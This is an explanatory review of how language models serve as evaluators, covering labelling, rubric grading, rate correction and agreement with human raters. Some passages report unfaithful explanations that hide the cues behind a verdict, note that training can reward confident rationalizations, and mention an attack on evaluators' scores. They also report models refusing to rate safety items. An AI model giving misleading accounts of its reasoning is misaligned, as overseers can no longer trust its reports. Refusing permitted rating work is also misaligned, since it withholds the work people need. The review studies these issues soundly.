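The models' tendency to avoid ties seems to be part of the cause. In *PARIKSHA*, when human annotators found made-up information in both answers, the LLM evaluator still chose a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. Yagubyan also found that models often chose a winner when their own scores for the two answers were almost equal, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. This is weaker evidence, because the scores averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a gap.

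Wang, Zhang and Choi cite research in which scores were easier to manipulate than comparisons, using text written specifically to attack the evaluator. The same paper cites evidence that people, like models, are more easily swayed by length and tone when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time.

Training may reduce the conflict between scores and comparisons. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to both score and compare the same answers, and rewarded it when the results matched. On one test, its agreement with human annotators was 76.8% with this stage of training and 74.5% without it.

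## Category labels

Annotators often sort texts into categories instead of scoring or comparing them. They mark a comment as rude or not rude, choose one of six topics for a tweet, or tick the rubric items that an answer satisfies. A language model can do the same if the prompt names the categories and explains how to tell them apart.

With two categories, a label can be wrong in two ways. If a library uses a model to find complaints among its messages, the model might miss a complaint or label a question as one. The model's sensitivity is the share of complaints that it labels as complaints, and its specificity is the share of all other messages that it labels correctly. BLEU and BERTScore have no such error rates because they give similarity scores, such as 0.76, which can't be counted as right or wrong until someone chooses a cutoff.

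A trained classifier also produces labels, but it learns its categories from labelled examples. If the library decides that suggestions no longer count as complaints, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. With a language model, the library only has to add a sentence to the prompt and check a sample of the new labels against human labels.

### ChatGPT and crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested labelling with a codebook, a set of written rules for applying categories. The codebook came from an earlier project on content moderation, which is how social media companies decide which posts to remove or flag. Under its rules, a tweet about Twitter's policies is relevant, but a tweet that Twitter has marked as disputed is not, because it is an example of moderation rather than a discussion of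 it.

The researchers gave the same instructions to three trained political science students, to Mechanical Turk workers with good records, and to GPT-3.5. The 6,183 texts were tweets about content moderation, tweets by members of the US Congress, and newspaper articles. Depending on the task, the raters decided whether a text was relevant, whether it supported repealing a particular internet law, or what its topic or angle was.

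Accuracy was measured as agreement with the students' labels, and the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average. Each of the model's labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label.

The model was more accurate than the crowd workers but still often wrong. When it only had to decide whether a text was relevant, it matched the students on 83% of the Congress tweets, 81% of the articles and 70% of the older tweets about moderation. On a new sample from 2023, it matched them on only 59%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. It often mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples in the prompt. These figures exclude every text on which two students disagreed, so they probably leave out many of the hardest cases.

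The paper also reports that two runs of the model gave the same label to 91% of texts, or 97% at a lower temperature, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. The model's higher agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two runs of one model share all its tendencies, as two different people would not.

Even this consistency depends on the task. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) had ChatGPT sort website texts into news and not news. Changing the prompt slightly, or just repeating it, could change the labels. Combining several answers helped, but Reiss still recommends against using ChatGPT's labels without checking them against human ones.

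Models did better in other early comparisons. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-4 labelled political tweets better than human annotators, and another in which openly available models outperformed crowd workers. However, crowd workers are not a demanding standard when they agree with each other on only 56% of texts.

Researchers usually collect labels to answer a further question, such as whether one group of politicians writes more politely than another. Their choice of model and prompt can change the answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that a researcher free to choose any of the tested models and prompts could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and a correct one in 98.9%. With only the best models to choose from, the figures were 66.5% and 95.1%. A researcher who tries several prompts and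 keeps the one with the most interesting result may therefore report a wrong conclusion.

### Rubric lines

A researcher can also split a rubric into separate criteria and have the model mark each one as met or not met. HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations that Bagaria and colleagues used, works this way. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. For example, an answer that meets criteria worth 9, 5 and −4 points, out of a possible 20, scores 50%.

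In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of these conversations for Japan, with 1,022 rubric lines. To choose an evaluator, they had two physicians mark the lines for one chatbot answer per conversation, and a team that included other physicians settled the disagreements. Nine evaluator setups then marked the same answers, one rubric line at a time.

The researchers measured agreement with balanced F1, also known as macro-F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, defines it as the average of two scores, one for each label. If two raters both mark *a* lines as met and *d* lines as not met, and disagree on *e* lines, then

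$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+e} + \frac{2d}{2d+e}\right)$$

If physicians mark 90 of 100 lines as met and a model marks all 100 as met, they agree on 90% of lines. Macro-F1 is only 0.47, however, because the model misses all 10 lines that physicians marked as not met.

| Rater | Compared with | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best evaluator | Settled labels | 0.851 |
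| Claude Opus 5.5 | Settled labels | 0.850 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, the worst evaluator | Settled labels | 0.795 |
| One physician | The other physician | 0.756 |
| First physician | Settled labels | 0.858 |
| Second physician | Settled labels | 0.898 |

Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine models scored higher against the settled labels than the physicians did against each other. But the settled labels were an easier target, because settling disagreements removes some individual quirks. The physicians scored higher than every model against the settled labels, but this comparison favors the physicians because those labels are mostly their own. The best models were probably about as good as a single physician.

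All nine were stricter than the settled labels, however, and lowered the average score by between 0.05 and 0.22, where 1 is full marks. Letting Qwen3.8-27B reason before answering slightly reduced its agreement.

A model can also correctly apply a rubric line that is itself wrong. One chatbot told a user with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. It scored 0.51 with a direct translation of the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 with a version adapted for Japan. Of 54 answers from 18 chatbots, none met the line requiring Brazilian numbers and 48 met the Japanese version. Another line in the original rubric deducted 8 points for telling a user what to do when the ambulance arrives, which is good advice. Comparing the model's marks with those of physicians using the same faulty lines wouldn't reveal either mistake.

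The models look worse when experts agree more closely. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had professionals write rubrics for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. A typical line requires a report to mention that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. When two more experts marked 1,127 of the lines again, agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The best evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 0.792. F1 and kappa are different measures, but a model with an F1 of 0.795 in the Japanese test had a kappa of only 0.59, so Gemini probably matched the experts much less closely than they matched each other. It did much better in physics (0.873) than in chemistry (0.702). Newer models may have narrowed the gap with the experts.

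Clearer rubric lines don't necessarily make evaluators agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five evaluators on material that included HealthBench. Rewriting the rubrics without using human labels increased the evaluators' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people.

### Correcting a reported rate

Researchers often summarize labels as a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. If the labels contain errors, the rate is usually wrong too, and collecting more labels from the same model doesn't fix it.

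Suppose a model correctly accepts 90% of correct answers and correctly rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 are correct. The model accepts 450 of those and, by mistake, 150 of the others, so the researcher reports 60% instead of 50%. If 800 answers are correct, the model accepts 720 of them and 60 of the others, and the researcher reports 78%. In general, if *t* is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected observed rate is

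$$p = t\,q_1 + (1-t)(1-q_0)$$

With these error rates, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. The errors also shrink the observed differences between chatbots. A true improvement from 50% to 80% appears as one from 60% to 78%, or 18 points instead of 30.

Solving the equation for *t* gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

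The formula corrects an observed rate of 60% to (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The evaluator must do better than chance, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

In practice, a researcher has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a 95% confidence interval that includes it. Apart from small adjustments that matter mainly for small samples, the interval is

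$$t \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}}$$

where *n* is the number of answers that only the model labelled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the human-labelled sample. Each term under the root is the uncertainty from one of the three estimates, and a worse evaluator makes the denominator smaller and the interval wider.

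With 1,000 model labels and 100 human-labelled answers of each kind, the corrected interval in the example is 50% plus or minus 10 points. A researcher who ignored the model's errors would report 60% plus or minus 3 points, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. Unlimited model labels would narrow the corrected interval only to about 9 points either way, so narrowing it further requires more human labels.

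Lee and colleagues say that with these error rates and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 human labels are needed for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their formula seems to require about 360 if half the answers in the sample are correct and half are incorrect. For an observed rate of 60%, it requires about 640. They also show that an uneven sample can narrow the interval. At an observed rate of 30%, for instance, the sample should contain about four incorrect answers for every correct one. But nobody knows which answers are incorrect until people have labelled them, so this mostly helps teams that already have labelled answers to choose from.

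Adding model labels can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the researcher reported the result, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with the 9 points from 200 human labels and unlimited model labels. At a true rate of 50%, an evaluator that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat human labels alone. None of the seven evaluators that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

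When Lee and colleagues used the correction to estimate the win rates of six chatbots, it removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish similar chatbots.

Other methods can give narrower intervals but may fail when the human-labelled sample has a different true rate from the new answers. One of them, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample (human minus model) to the observed rate. In the example, a sample in which half the answers are correct gives a difference of −10 points. If 80% of the new answers are correct, the model labels 78% as correct, and the method changes this to 68%. The formula from 1978 gives 80%, because it takes only the model's error rates from the sample.

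Those error rates have to be the same for every system being rated, though, and they may not be. In the *ProfBench* tests, Llama 3.1 405B marked too many rubric lines as met for every chatbot, but the excess was 11.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and only 6.1 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1's excess was between 4.6 and 5.5 points for all three chatbots tested, a difference that would hardly affect a ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to justify using one human-labelled sample to correct the results of several systems.

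The same correction works for more than two categories, but the researcher has to estimate how often the model confuses each category with every other one. Six categories require a table of 36 proportions, and rare categories may have too few examples to fill it in. The method also treats the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for subjective categories.

### Rare failures

Errors do the most damage when the category is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages contain a serious failure, and an evaluator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It catches 9 of the failures and also flags about 100 harmless messages. It labels 99% of messages correctly, but only about 8% of the messages it flags contain a serious failure.

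Correcting the rate doesn't help much here. The evaluator flags about 1.09% of messages. If the researcher estimates its specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, the formula gives a failure rate slightly below zero. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 human-labeled harmless messages.

MagicSchool, the education company with 21 evaluators, had this problem in a test on 2,482 invented requests, each answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators failed an answer in only 7.7% of their verdicts on average, but that produced 4,002 flags, of which the team judged 24 (0.6%) correct. After the changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct.

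The team ran most evaluators three to five times and flagged an answer only if it failed every time. This removes most false flags caused by random errors. With three independent runs, a harmless answer that has a 20% chance of failing each run has a 0.8% chance of being flagged. But an answer that the model wrongly fails 95% of the time still has an 86% chance of being flagged, and a real failure that the model detects 90% of the time has only a 73% chance.

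The team changed the rubrics to address errors that repeating the ratings doesn't remove. The flattery rubric used to fail any answer with three phrases of excessive praise close together, so it failed answers from teachers' tools that praised a pupil and then gave useful corrections. The new version fails an answer only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching. The team also chose a model for each evaluator, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and writing and GPT-5.4 for maths and structure.

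The team's paper, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, doesn't separate the effects of these changes. In an early trial with three evaluators, going from one run to three cut the number of flags by about 40%, far less than the final drop of 98%. Judging by the team's records, the rubrics seem to have mattered most.

The rise in the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49% is also somewhat uncertain. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the team dismissed many of the earlier ones with fixed rules, which may have discarded some real failures. That might partly explain why the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43 on the same answers, even though the new setup was designed to flag less. The team also used these answers to choose the final settings, so the evaluators may do worse on new answers. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for answers that were cut off or badly formatted, not the safety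 or teaching problems that most of the evaluators look for.

Nobody labelled the answers that passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown. The evaluators caught all 570 failures that the team wrote as a check, but the team had deliberately made these obvious and dropped borderline cases. Some evaluators were tested on as few as 12, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. MagicSchool accepts the risk of missed failures because the flags only help its staff decide what to improve, while a separate system alerts teachers to worrying messages in real time. The team warns that requiring every run to fail before raising a flag would be the wrong rule for a real-time alert system.

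## Written explanations

A language model can explain its rating in words, which no traditional metric does. For example, anyone can trace the BLEU score of "the cat sat on the hat" to the words and phrases it shares with the reference, but this doesn't show the translator that the cat is on the wrong object. A language model can write that in one sentence. Zheng and colleagues name such explanations as one of the two main benefits of LLM evaluators, along with scale. Human ratings often come without reasons too, a point Chehbouni and colleagues quote from another paper.

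People ask for explanations because writing out reasons may improve the verdict, the comments may help someone fix the text, or a researcher may want to find out why the model gave that verdict. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Suppose a model gives the library notice summary a 3 and comments that it leaves out the extra time for returning books. The comment is useful to whoever revises the summary, even if the model gives nearly every summary a 3.

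### Reasoning before the verdict

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could mark maths. They showed it two chatbots' answers to each of ten questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers, explain briefly, then give a verdict | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare the answers | 6 of 20 |
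| Compare the answers with a reference solution | 3 of 20 |

The default prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, so the improvement came from solving the problem rather than from explaining. GPT-4 wrote the reference solution itself, without seeing the chatbots' answers. When it could see those answers while solving a problem, it often made the same mistake they did. With only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

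In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, which GPT-4 got right when it answered the question separately. When judging between answers of $115 and $295, it first said $295 was correct. It then calculated the right subtotals, $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295.

It also matters whether the reason comes before the verdict or after it. If the verdict *y* comes first and the reason *r* second, the probability of the whole reply to a prompt *x* is

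$$p(y, r \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y)$$

If a model gives its verdict first, the reason it writes afterwards can't have affected that verdict. The model writes whatever is likely to follow the verdict, which is usually a justification. If the reason comes first, it can affect the verdict but may not, because the model may already be likely to give one answer and write reasons that lead to it.

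Many models now reason at length before they reply, and this helps with some kinds of judgment. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) switched this reasoning on and off in small Qwen3 models. The models picked the better of two answers in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for which the right choice is known. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy.

| Setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
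|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| No reasoning, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| No reasoning, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points and took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. It also made the model less sensitive to the order of the answers. On safety, the rubric helped more than reasoning did, probably because what counts as a safe answer depends on a policy that someone has to state explicitly. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

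Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, which tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of answer pairs. Reasoning helped most with maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped the model little and sometimes made its judgements worse. In the failures the researchers examined, the model's reasoning had led it to considerations irrelevant to the question.

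Written feedback can be unnecessary when the prompt contains a good rubric and a reference answer. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers either directly or after writing feedback. With both the rubric and the reference, the correlation with human scores was 0.664 for direct scores and 0.666 with feedback first. Without them, writing feedback first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Perhaps the model uses the feedback partly to work out what a good answer would contain, which the rubric and reference already provide.

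Stronger models may also need written reasons less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most models became less consistent when the prompt forbade an explanation before the verdict. But a few of the best models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly on hard comparisons.

In the closest recent counterpart to the maths test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models mark answers to 600 very difficult questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and lowering their reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. Comparing an answer with a key takes little reasoning, though, and the models still did some at the low setting. The accuracy figure is also slightly inflated, because for 553 of the questions the researchers treated the verdict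 that at least 90% of their evaluator setups agreed on as the truth. A mistake that nearly all the setups made would therefore have counted as correct.

### Feedback on the text

Feedback can be useful if it is correct and specific enough to act on, whether or not it reveals how the model reached its verdict. For example, if the model writes that the three subtotals add up to $280, the reader can check the sum and correct the answer.

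Models don't always give specific advice when they explain a verdict. In Zheng and colleagues' main example of an explained verdict, GPT-4 criticises a chatbot's repetitive answer about the US central bank and advises it to give relevant, clear and accurate examples. That advice would apply to almost any weak answer. A specific comment, such as "Add that books due during the closure can come back by 9 May" on a library's closure notice, would help a writer far more.

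Specific feedback requires the model to find the fault, which is harder than noticing that one exists. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors at known places in chains of reasoning and deleted steps from others. LLM evaluators were much better at detecting that a chain contained an error than at locating it, and they overrated the completeness of chains with missing steps. Such an evaluator might be good enough to filter out bad answers, but someone repairing an answer needs to know where it goes wrong.

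Explanations can also help people catch the evaluator's mistakes. In the padded-list test, Claude-v1 preferred a repetitive answer about molecular biology partly because it named the person who coined a term. The other answer named him too, so anyone who reads both can see that this is no reason to prefer the repetitive one.

Written explanations may persuade readers who should be checking them. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed human annotators GPT-4's judgment when they disagreed with it. The annotators found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Chiang and Lee's teachers likewise accepted most of ChatGPT's ratings and reasons. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. That is possible, but these figures don't show whether the annotators' new choices were better than their old ones, since a convincing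 defence of a wrong verdict would also change minds.

Plausible reasoning misled some models. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged a set of answers, about 36% of which were correct. It accepted 63.8% of them when it saw only the answers and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The larger Qwen3-32B had less room to get worse because it accepted 90.2% even without the reasoning.

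No one revised a text in these experiments, so they don't show whether feedback from a model leads to better drafts. To find out, researchers could give some writers a model's comments, others a person's comments and others none, then have people compare the revisions without knowing which kind of feedback, if any, each writer had received.

### Explanations as evidence of the cause

GPT-4 once compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. When answer A came first, GPT-4 wrote that A covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code. When B came first, it wrote that B covered a wider range, such as addressing people by their titles. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone and mentions things that are in the answers, but neither mentions the order, which decided the verdict.

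An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use "rationalization" for explanations that persuade people but cite features that didn't cause the decision. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this also matters in training, because a reward model is given only the written reasoning, so rewarding reasoning that looks good can teach a model to write confident rationalizations.

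Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment. They keep the texts *X* the same and change a cue *C* that shouldn't matter, such as a label naming the author. Tapwal and colleagues require that

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Here *r* is the verdict, *e* is the explanation, and $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. Neither the verdict nor the explanation should change with the cue. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention the cue, it has left out a cause of the verdict.

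In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran such a test with 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a line dating one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, and then swapped the dates. The table shows how often each model chose the first text.

| Model and texts | First text from 2025 | First text from 1950 | Reasons that mention the date |
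|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 0% |

Labels about the author had similar effects. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a person and the other to a language model, and 61% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. No explanation mentioned the labels, and the explanations instead gave reasons such as clarity and completeness.

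The drop from 72% to 42% means that the dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts. Its explanations for those verdicts are unfaithful, because it left the date out of all of them. In the other pairs, GPT-4o may have preferred the same answer with or without the dates, in which case it had no reason to mention them. A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since science from 1950 may be outdated, but a judge that relies on the date for that reason should still mention it.

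The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason. The experiment therefore shows that a justification written after the verdict can omit a cause of that verdict. Reasons written first might have mentioned the labels more often.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) kept this order in a larger test, with six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most models almost never mentioned the labels. Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 percentage points, yet it never mentioned a date. But for factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 58%. For stories, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in only 13%, although swapping the labels shifted its choices by 74 points.

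A model's explanation can mention a factor that made little difference, as well as omit one that decided the verdict. When the same two models judged factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their choices by only 3 points and 0 points, respectively. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but the labels had no consistent effect.

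Some biases show up in explanations. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that models openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. Reading a sample of explanations takes little effort and can reveal such biases, but finding none doesn't mean the verdicts are unbiased.

Models that reason before answering may explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. However, that study used only one kind of hint, and the models answered multiple-choice questions rather than rating texts. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness varied with where and how the prompt gave the hint.

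Researchers also disagree about what it shows when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. One paper cited in *Lie to Me* argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a label might make a model look harder for faults in one answer. If the model finds real faults and lowers its rating because of them, its explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it gives are real. *Lie to Me* also describes tests that avoid this problem. Researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

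Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure that makes the verdict depend on written evidence. The model first writes notes on each summary for each criterion, quoting the source. It must then score the summaries using only these notes, which it can't edit, and the scores determine the ranking. The researchers report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. A label can still influence which passages the model quotes, so it is safer to remove labels from the prompt, but cues such as length or order can't be removed.

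### Human annotators' reasons

A defender of LLM evaluators can reply that people's stated reasons are unreliable too. An annotator who loves a story may give it a generous grammar score because of the halo effect, then justify the score by pointing to a well-built sentence. If the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured second answers partly because of their position, probably none of them wrote that down as a reason.

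This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects LLM evaluators only because their explanations may be unfaithful. Most rating forms ask people only for a number, so a model's explanation rarely replaces a better one. But the reply doesn't make the model's explanation better evidence. Hidden influences can also do more damage in a model, because one model may apply the same shortcut to thousands of texts, while averaging across annotators removes some of their individual quirks.

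A model's shortcuts are easier to test than an annotator's. A researcher can swap the labels and show a model the same pair again, and it will have no memory of the first time, whereas an annotator might well remember the texts and try to be consistent. A team that suspects its model of favouring recent answers can change the dates and count how many verdicts change. This is much more informative than asking the model for its reasons.

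## How closely a model must match people to stand in for them

Papers often say that a model mimics human annotators, which can mean at least four things: it gives each text the same rating people do, ranks systems in the same order, leads a study to the same conclusion, or reproduces the spread of people's opinions. A model can do one of these well and another badly.

### Ten replies and three models

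Suppose two chatbots, Oak and Pine, each write five replies to library users. Five people label the ten replies as helpful (Y) or not helpful (N). Three models then label the same replies.

| | Oak's replies | Pine's replies | Matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said Y, out of 5 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 0 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 0 | |
| Majority of the people | Y Y Y Y N | Y Y Y N N | |
| Model A | Y Y Y N N | Y Y Y Y N | 8 of 10 |
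| Model B | Y Y N Y Y | N Y Y Y N | 6 of 10 |
| Model C | Y Y N N N | Y N N N N | 6 of 10 |

Model A has the highest agreement, but both of its mistakes favor Pine. It rates four of Pine's replies and three of Oak's as helpful, while the majority does the reverse. A library that relied on Model A would pick the wrong chatbot. Model B makes twice as many mistakes, but they cancel out, so it gives each chatbot the right total.

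Model C is too strict. It ranks Oak first, as people do, but it labels only two of Oak's replies and one of Pine's as helpful. People labeled most of each chatbot's replies as helpful, so the library would reach the opposite conclusion about both chatbots if it relied on Model C.

None of the models' answers show how divided people were. All five people liked Oak's first reply and only three liked its fourth, but a single Y looks the same in both cases. Matching people's overall share of Y answers isn't enough either. People said Y 30 times out of 50, and a program that answered Y at random 60% of the time would match that share without processing the replies.

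More replies wouldn't help if the mistakes followed the same pattern. With 1,000 replies, Model A could agree with people 80% of the time and still choose the wrong chatbot.

How much each kind of match matters depends on the job. A developer comparing two chatbots mainly needs the model to rank them in the same order people would. A program that hides rude comments needs the right label for each comment, and a researcher studying what people find offensive may need the model to reproduce the spread of people's ratings. Most of the evidence concerns agreement on individual items.

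### Agreement on MT-Bench

The best-known evidence that models can match people comes from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots to its 80 questions, and collected about 3,000 votes. They measured how often GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a randomly chosen person, and how often two randomly chosen people gave the same verdict. These are the figures for the first question in each conversation:

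| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 33% |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was again 85% and 66%, while agreement between two people was 82% and 67%. So GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. But the often-quoted figure of over 80% leaves out roughly a third of the verdicts, including those that GPT-4 changed when the answers were shown in the opposite order.

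Matching the rate at which two people agree is also easier than it sounds. Suppose that on every question, 90% of people prefer the same answer. Two random people then agree 82% of the time. A model that always picked the majority's answer would agree with a random person 90% of the time, and one that picked it on 95% of questions would agree 86% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is about what one would expect from a model that occasionally misses the popular answer.

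The six chatbots also differed a lot in quality, which made many of the comparisons easy. With ties left out, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for the most evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the least evenly matched. A developer who compares two versions of one system should expect agreement closer to 70%. GPT-4 ranked the six chatbots well, and the average win rates from its judgments closely followed those from people's judgments.

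### Agreement across tasks

MT-Bench covers one kind of judgment, a general preference between two answers. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items in total. JUDGE-BENCH is unrelated to JudgeBench. They prompted the models with the annotators' original instructions where these were available.

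They also estimated how well a single person matched the group's combined ratings. The table compares these estimates with the results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average correlation with people's graded ratings. The last two columns show Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman's rho for scores.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
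| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Plausibility of replies in phone calls | rho | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| English–German translation (2020) | rho | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of chatbot replies | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did better than a typical person on recipes and worse than chance on safety. The last column probably favours people somewhat, since each person's own ratings seem to count towards the group's. Even so, no single figure could describe GPT-4o's agreement with people. It also wasn't always the best model. On the SummEval news summaries, its average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.54 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B.

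Bavaresco and colleagues attribute some of the poor results on toxicity and safety to the models' safety training, which can lead them to refuse or to give an explanation instead of a rating. They replaced unusable answers with random ones, which lowered the scores of models that often refused. GPT-4o gave usable answers at least 98% of the time, so refusals can't explain much of its overall results.

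All 11 models matched the graded ratings of non-experts better than those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts, like models, may rely more on surface features, but they call this speculative. Whatever the reason, a team that needs expert judgments can't rely on a model's agreement with non-experts.

### The 2026 audit

These models date from 2024 or earlier. The most extensive check of newer ones is the June 2026 audit by Norman and colleagues, which collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 evaluators. Besides MT-Bench, it used JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and RewardBench. The table shows results for five of the evaluators.

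| Evaluator | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
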